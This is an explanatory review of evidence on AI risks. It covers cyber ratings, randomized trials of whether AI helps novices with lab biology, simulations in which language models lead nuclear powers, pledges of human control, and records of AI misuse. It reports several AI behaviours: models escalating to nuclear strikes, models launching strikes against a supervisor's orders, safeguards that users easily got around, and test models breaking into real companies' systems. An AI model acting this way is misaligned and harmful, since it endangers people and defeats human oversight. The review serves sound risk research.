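This is strong evidence of unusual ability, but it covers only two products, and OpenAI has withheld their names because users may not have installed the fixes. Whether two products amount to "many" important systems is debatable, especially since Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In December, the results from Zero Energy strengthened the case for the other route to Critical, new attacks on hardened targets. The AI Security Institute considers those results consistent with OpenAI's rating.

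EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. The cybersecurity rating is now much better supported than the biology one, even though OpenAI first rated a model High in biology more than a year before it first rated one Critical in cybersecurity.

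### The gap between scores and risk

Turner, who has worked in or around biodefence for about 15 years, reviewed hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity. His main theme is the gap between what the tests measure and real-world risk.

An example shows how large that distance can be. Suppose an attack needs five steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 3,000. If AI made one step certain to succeed, a test of that step would show success rising from 20% to 100%, but the whole attack would still fail more than 99% of the time. Even so, its chance of success would rise fivefold, to about 1 in 600, which could matter a great deal if enough people tried.

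Evaluators mostly accept this criticism. The AI Security Institute warns that its tests leave out some of what determines real-world effects. But it also thinks it may generally underestimate what models can do, so a modest score doesn't prove that a model is safe. It has also tried to check its results against reality, for example by having laboratory staff try some of the experimental instructions that models wrote. These instructions proved workable.

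Newer tests also go beyond question answering. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished academic experiments, so it cannot have memorised the answers. Another uses harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can do alone.

The evaluators' reply is more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology. Testers can keep adding defenders and real products to a practice network until the test is very close to a real attack. But no written or simulated test fully captures the physical work behind a biological attack, including the manual skills that beginners usually lack. Measuring how much a model's advice helps with that work requires trials with people in a laboratory.

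## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

The most direct test of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is to give it to some of them and not to others. In the largest trial of this kind, novices with mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to complete a series of difficult tasks than novices who had only the internet. Other novices did much better with AI on computer-based work. A later analysis suggests that bad advice from the models explains some of the failures in the laboratory. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

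### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers either to a group that can use AI and the internet or to a control group that can use only the internet. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might also be more motivated or better at practical work, which would make AI seem more helpful than it is. The control group has internet access because people without AI would still have search engines and videos.

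Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they assign a harmless task that requires some of the same skills. It is difficult to choose a task that is hard enough for AI to noticeably raise the success rate, but easy enough that enough people succeed to compare those who had AI with those who didn't. Any such task also leaves out some of the obstacles to a real attack, such as getting materials without attracting attention.

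### From plans to a first laboratory pilot

The first trials involved no laboratory work. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people, from novices to experts, plan hypothetical attacks. Plans made with AI were not significantly better than plans made with the internet alone, scoring slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another. The models often refused to help, so the results partly reflect their safeguards.

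Later models were more useful for planning. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology experiment, compared with a group using the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the figure for the AI group would be 54%.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had no experience of laboratory biology, and asked them to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

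With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but the ones it describes across both attempts add up to only two. Staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which may have hidden some of AI's effect.

The pilot was more useful for showing how people used AI. While preparing it, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound, but it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but some volunteers complained that reading its long answers slowed them down.

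### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the much larger trial whose results forecasters had tried to predict. Active Site ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. Half were studying a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

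Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them try as often as they liked.

The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The organisers blocked AI tools for the control group. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

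Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three. The table combines their results with the rounded figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
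| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so a few different outcomes could have changed the main result. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the totals would have been 6 of 77 and 3 of 76, and AI would have appeared to double the success rate.

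Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of novices' success rate with AI to their success rate without it. The result is therefore compatible with AI reducing novices' chances of success by about three-quarters or making them 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The trial could easily have missed a meaningful benefit. A trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues also expected more successes in both groups than occurred. The trial is good evidence against an effect as large as the researchers assumed, but weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

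Many more people succeeded at cell culture, so that comparison is more informative. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, with a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Hong and colleagues also tested three other tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of the four and the results were independent, the chance of at least one P value this low would be about 22%.

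Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, the gap in cell culture was larger (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant. But people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other, so this comparison loses some of the benefit of random assignment. The AI group as a whole also finished the cell culture task about six days earlier.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. Under this model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 85% probability that AI helps at all. If 20% of novices can complete a task unaided, the estimate implies that 28% could do so with AI, with a plausible range of 15% to 52%.

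The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one, but it fits the participants' partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices somewhat, even though the main result is slightly in the other direction.

The effect in a real attack could be larger or smaller. The laboratory provided all the equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project, which a real attacker would have to do. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, would probably be more motivated than a student paid by the hour, and could ask other people for help.

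### Much larger gains on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets of tests. Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%.

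On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22%. On a related test about human pathogens, novices averaged 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts averaged 31%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25% and experts scored 33%.

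The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, while novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The comparison shows what novices can do with AI and time, but not that they understood the subject better than an expert.

The groups were also small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternately with and without AI. Comparing each person with themselves controls for differences in ability, but ten people's habits may not be typical. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the longer computer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had tested AI models before, which may have made them better than average at using AI.

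AI showed no benefit on one task, in which participants had to design a virology experiment and everyone received a scientific paper describing the method they needed. The control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving everyone the paper removed much of AI's advantage, because novices no longer had to search for the information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

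Both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the larger gains on a computer. A more likely explanation is that a novice can copy a model's correct answer onto a test without understanding it, but has to interpret laboratory advice and carry it out.

Even on written tests, people often made poor use of AI. Models working alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices with access to them. Participants did better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, but a few had found its questions online, so the researchers stopped using it early.

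About 90% of the participants with AI gave no indication that they had found its safeguards hard to get around. Some may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and developers have strengthened their safeguards since, but the figure is still a poor result for the protections of 2025.

### Bad advice as well as inexperienced hands

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, tested the obvious explanation for the laboratory result, that AI can't teach people to work with their hands. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI.

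They concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the practical work.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 members of the AI group used the wrong materials in their last attempt, including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 56 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41%, about double the 21% that the original figures implied.

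The true effect of inexperience is probably in between, because people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right materials and method, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the control group. This calculation is optimistic, but it shows how much wrong advice could have lowered the AI group's success rate.

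Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes the earlier models made. They also handle badly written questions much better, which matters because beginners often don't know what to ask. The study tested only the models' answers, with no new volunteers in a laboratory, so it doesn't show how many more novices would succeed.

The reanalysis makes the original result less reassuring. Better models might not help much with a lack of practical skills, but wrong advice caused some of the failures, so a repeat with current models could well find a larger effect. The reanalysis does not show that the effect would be large across the whole core sequence, because few people in either group overcame the separate obstacle of virus production.

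Poor use of AI may also have contributed. Participants could have shown the models photographs of their work, but 40% of the AI group never did. Even so, people who used AI more heavily, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. By contrast, the AI Security Institute reported that novices in its own laboratory studies succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. It had not published the details by December 2025, and the link between use and success might exist only because motivated people both asked more questions and worked harder.

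### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The larger disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that people acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) argues that this knowledge is important in weapons programmes. If it is the main obstacle, an AI that can only explain things should be of limited use to a beginner.

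Romero-Severson and colleagues think the main barrier for untrained people in many areas of biology is a lack of skill rather than a lack of information. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also describes tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks of the trial, people with AI became less confident that it was helping them, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped.

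Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or within weeks without it, but needs years to learn how to work out why an experiment has failed in an unfamiliar way. They think biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

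US institutions awarded 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international biology competition each year. Both figures have been cited as evidence that basic laboratory skills are common. They show that many people can learn the skills, but most of those people had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so the figures are weaker evidence about someone learning alone and in secret.

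The Active Site trial gives some support to both sides. Experts expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on technique and a trained eye, yet 55% of the novices without AI managed it in eight weeks. Far fewer completed the other core tasks, even with unlimited attempts and every tool they needed. Wrong choices made on a computer explain only some of the failures on the DNA task.

Jia and colleagues are probably right that having to learn basic manual skills delays a determined novice more than it stops one. Their stronger claim, that an attacker could do without expert judgement, is harder to test because it depends on the weapon and on what goes wrong. AI's ability to diagnose failures may matter more than its ability to teach manual skills, and a trial in which people follow a well-understood procedure may not measure its ability to diagnose failures well.

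### Novices or trained people

Critics of these trials also question the choice of participants. Trained people can ask better questions and notice when a model is wrong, so they may benefit from a new model before beginners do. If governments wait until a trial shows that novices can complete dangerous work, people with some training may already have had useful help for years. Some past attackers had training. For example, the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the US to an experienced army scientist.

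Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. In a hypothetical country with 100 million novices and 100,000 trained biologists, if one person in a million from either group attempted an attack, there would be an average of 100 novice attackers and 0.1 trained ones. If novices succeeded once in 10,000 attempts and biologists once in ten, each group would have 0.01 expected successes. Tripling the novices' success rate would then add 0.02 expected successful attacks, while raising the biologists' success rate from 10% to 15% would add only 0.005.

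These numbers are invented, and small changes could reverse the conclusion, so neither group is obviously the right one to study. People with some relevant training, such as a biology degree, may matter most because they are fairly numerous and already have some practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

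Trials of trained people have so far involved planning and other paper exercises, and AI developers ran most of them. In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Those in the AI groups used a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. With AI, the experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

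Anthropic found a clearer effect in its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a planning exercise with AI and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This is some of the best evidence that current models help trained people, but it covers only planning, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

Practical work may slow experts down too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Scientists already have many of the skills that novices lack, so this suggests that experiments take time for reasons that advice alone can't remove.

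### The trials that are missing

By mid-2026, researchers had published at least 11 controlled trials of whether AI helps people with biology. None tested people with laboratory experience in an actual laboratory. Such a trial would be harder to run, because experts differ far more from one another than beginners do. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results.

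Hardly any public trials cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the biology results are no substitute because the obstacles are so different. Active Site thinks its approach could extend to chemical synthesis. Nuclear work is much harder to imitate in a trial because it involves secret knowledge and controlled materials. For cyberattacks, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes a human uplift study of people below expert level, which the AI Security Institute commissioned.

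Anthropic's trial tested a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, but covered only planning. Laboratory trials can take so long that new models come out before they finish. In an article for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, a co-author of the Active Site trial writes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The article recommends running a laboratory trial about every six months, with AI companies sharing the costs or public institutes covering them. It also argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to build.

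A repeat of the Active Site trial would probably need to be larger. With a success rate of 6.6% in the control group, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues think researchers should focus less on reaching statistical significance and more on recording where people get stuck and how AI helps them. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports this advice, since it used notebooks and conversations to explain failures that the success rates had hidden. But governments also need to know how large the effect is, which requires more participants.

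## Simulated crises and nuclear decisions

AI could make nuclear war more likely without helping anyone build a bomb. In a crisis, an AI system might report an attack that isn't happening, or advise a leader to escalate when waiting would be safer. A government that feared a rival's AI could find or disable its hidden missiles and submarines might also launch its nuclear weapons before it lost them.

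Nobody can test these dangers in a real crisis, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. The models often threaten to use nuclear weapons. How often they go beyond threats depends heavily on how the researchers set up the crisis.

### Early simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now obsolete. Four were ordinary chatbots: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. The fifth, GPT-4-Base, lacked the training that makes a model safer and better at following instructions. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran 150 simulations, ten for each model from each of three starting points: a neutral situation,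 an invasion and a cyberattack.

All five models escalated at the start, and all tended to build up their armed forces. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while nuclear strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat and about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base's behavior is a good argument for safety training, but it is weak evidence of how the models people use would behave.

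Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the US and China to both 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and three GPT models. The models simulated 80 games in each set-up. Players had two rounds of decisions and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine.

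All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon choose targets. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices, so the models were a poor substitute for a group of people who disagree.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose actions, which did not have to match their announcements. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and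 cities.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level at least once.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

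Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes short of all-out war, in 20 of 21 games (95%). A King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which can mean merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. The figure for use may be too high because it counts every action from a limited strike upwards, including two options that only threaten attacks on cities.

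The game's rules also favoured escalation. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, including a threat, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. A forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this happened 46 times and caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

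The game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A player that made concessions would therefore tend to lose, even if those concessions saved millions of lives, which the game had no way to represent. Some of the briefings also pushed players toward nuclear war. One told them that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action.

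Payne found that GPT-5.2 reached the level of a nuclear strike in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six games without one. A safety test that gave the model unlimited time could therefore have made it look far more cautious than it was under time pressure. But the deadline games also used different stories, including the one about annihilation, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. Payne acknowledges this problem, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result.

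### How much the question matters

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote its 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force.

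Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons in these answers, and each of the other models did so in less than 2% of them. Threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

Part of the gap between this study and Payne's comes from the number of decisions in each of Payne's games. The games lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one strike. The rest probably comes from Payne's rules and briefings, and from how each side reacted to the other.

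A rate of nuclear use from a single study means little, as three studies of GPT-5.2 got very different results. The model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation in Jensen and colleagues' study. In Payne's games, its nuclear use depended on the scenario. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched in 93% to 100% of runs, whatever the scenario or language.

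Language made a big difference to some other models in that study, although it should not affect whether a nuclear strike is wise. In two of the study's scenarios, three Claude models launched in 52 of 180 runs in English but in five of 180 in Japanese.

Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five runs agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). This difference may reflect countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. Many answers for China, for example, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

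This sensitivity can also make models safer. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, but there had been only about six across the ten original simulations.

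Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results do show that some of the early alarm was about careless set-ups. But if fewer than 50 extra words can make a model much less likely to escalate, a badly worded request from a frightened official might make it more likely to. Telling a model to avoid escalation may not work either. When Lamparth and colleagues added a president's priorities to the briefing, including avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese ships, perhaps because protecting American lives came first on the list.

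*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) also offers evidence against AI recklessness. It compared six models with human players in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's in the opening rounds but later diverged. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation.

### From a game to a real adviser

A model may behave differently if it treats the crisis as fiction. It might play to win if it treats the scenario as a game, or be unusually careful if it treats it as a safety test. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. Payne's countries were called State Alpha and State Beta, which sounds much more like a game. The models' written explanations don't settle how they treated the scenario, because they may not reflect what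 produced the choice.

Models would probably also have a different job in practice. Payne's models acted as leaders, but he notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic tool would summarise intelligence or draft options for an official, using documents and instructions that these experiments lacked. Jensen and colleagues came closer to this by asking models for recommendations, but the models had to choose from a fixed list of answers, which is still artificial. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

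Comparing models with human players has limited value. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that war games are meant to study human judgement, including why players distrust a piece of intelligence or how a team persuades itself to attack. On this view, games between models provide evidence about models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

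They also suggest that models escalate because of the text they learn from. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely appear. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

Human war games can show whether a model makes the same choices as experts in the same exercise, but not whether either would choose well in a real crisis, because the experts know that nobody will die. A model that perfectly imitated the experts would also reproduce their mistakes. There has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so there is no real outcome to check the games against.

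### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have promised that people, not machines, will decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. The promises differ in wording and scope. In November 2024, China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom go further by including actions critical to "informing" such decisions, which could cover the use of AI to analyse warnings.

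In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that detect attacks, advise leaders and transmit their orders. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this into practice. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but is not legally binding.

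Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) points out that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. One possible reason is that the resolution covers the whole command system, while most of these states' own promises cover only the final decision. The United States voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this vote to the US objection to a broader resolution on military AI, which US diplomats said risked creating "a global governance regime". The United Nations reported that the broader resolution passed by 167 votes to 5.

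Countries had another chance to address AI in nuclear command at the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third review in a row to end that way, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to American demands to mention Iran's nuclear programme. Even an agreed document might not have mentioned AI in nuclear command. InDepthNews reports that negotiators had already dropped the language on it, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts.

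### Why a human decision may not be enough

A leader who makes the final decision may still rely on a machine for most of what they know. Suppose an AI warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. If the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. An alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real, but a president who had heard that the system was "99.99% accurate" might be almost certain that missiles were coming.

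In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false, partly because it showed so few. A modern AI system might combine many sources into one confident assessment, which would make it harder for an officer to notice anything odd. The officer would also have only minutes to disagree, and wrongly overruling the system could mean failing to respond to a real attack.

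Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders who grow used to good advice may carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would effectively put the model in charge. Inconsistent answers make this worse. An official who asks a model once sees a single, well-argued recommendation and cannot tell that another run would have recommended something else. Asking the model the same question many times and showing the leader how the answers differ would be an easy improvement, though it would not help if every run made the same mistake.

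Human control prevents some failures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, which a system with no connection to the weapons could not do. However, governments may be tempted to give machines more authority. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them.

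### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Countries therefore hide some of their weapons on submarines or on trucks that keep moving. AI could make hiding harder by searching satellite images, radar data and underwater sound far faster than human analysts can. A country that thought its rival could find all its weapons might build more, let junior commanders launch them, or plan to fire as soon as it received warning of an attack. It might do so even if the rival's system didn't work, because it would have no safe way to check.

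The attacker's task is extremely difficult, however. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of destroying each of 20 mobile launchers would destroy all 20 only 36% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.5% chance against each one. A country with only four launchers is in much more danger, since a 95% chance against each would eliminate all of them 81% of the time. The fear is therefore most reasonable for countries with small arsenals.

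Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Light and most radio waves don't travel far through seawater, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI can pick out faint signals that an analyst would miss, but only if a sensor recorded them. Navies also have few recordings of a rival's submarines to train it on. Even after finding a submarine, an attacker has to know where it is when the weapon arrives. The defender can also use AI to plan less predictable routes or design better decoys.

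These are strong reasons to doubt that AI will soon make submarines easy to find. They are less reassuring about land-based missiles, which satellites can sometimes see. Much of what militaries can already track is secret, so outsiders can't settle the question, and a worried government may assume the worst. Two of the three full-scale nuclear attacks in Payne's games came in the scenario about an imminent first strike. One was an accident, but Gemini deliberately chose the other by the fourth turn.

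## Recorded attacks, accidents and misuse

By December 2026, AI had done much of the work in several serious hacking campaigns, and models under test had broken into real companies' systems. Nobody had publicly identified a mass-casualty CBRN attack that depended on AI, but this is weak evidence about how likely such an attack is.

### Where the records come from

Much of the public evidence comes from AI developers, who can see how people use their models but usually not what those people do with other tools. Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so readers can learn little about how common misuse is by counting them.

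Each of the other sources has its own blind spots.

| Source | What it shows best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | How attackers used one company's model | Use of other models, and users the developer never caught |
| Security companies' reports | Damage to victims | Victims who noticed nothing or never asked for help |
| Government assessments | Serious attacks and the states behind them | Anything the agencies keep secret |
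| Incident databases | Cases that reached the press | Quiet or gradual harm |
| Court cases | Evidence that the other side can challenge | Attackers who are abroad, dead or unidentified |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from use of Gemini, the group's own research, and investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant.

Government figures can be more complete but often measure something other than AI's role. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. It believed around 75% had links to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Neither figure shows how much AI contributed.

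The number of recorded incidents also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, it found a fourth, which dated from January. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so these cases might never have been recorded if the company had not searched.

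### The espionage campaign of 2025

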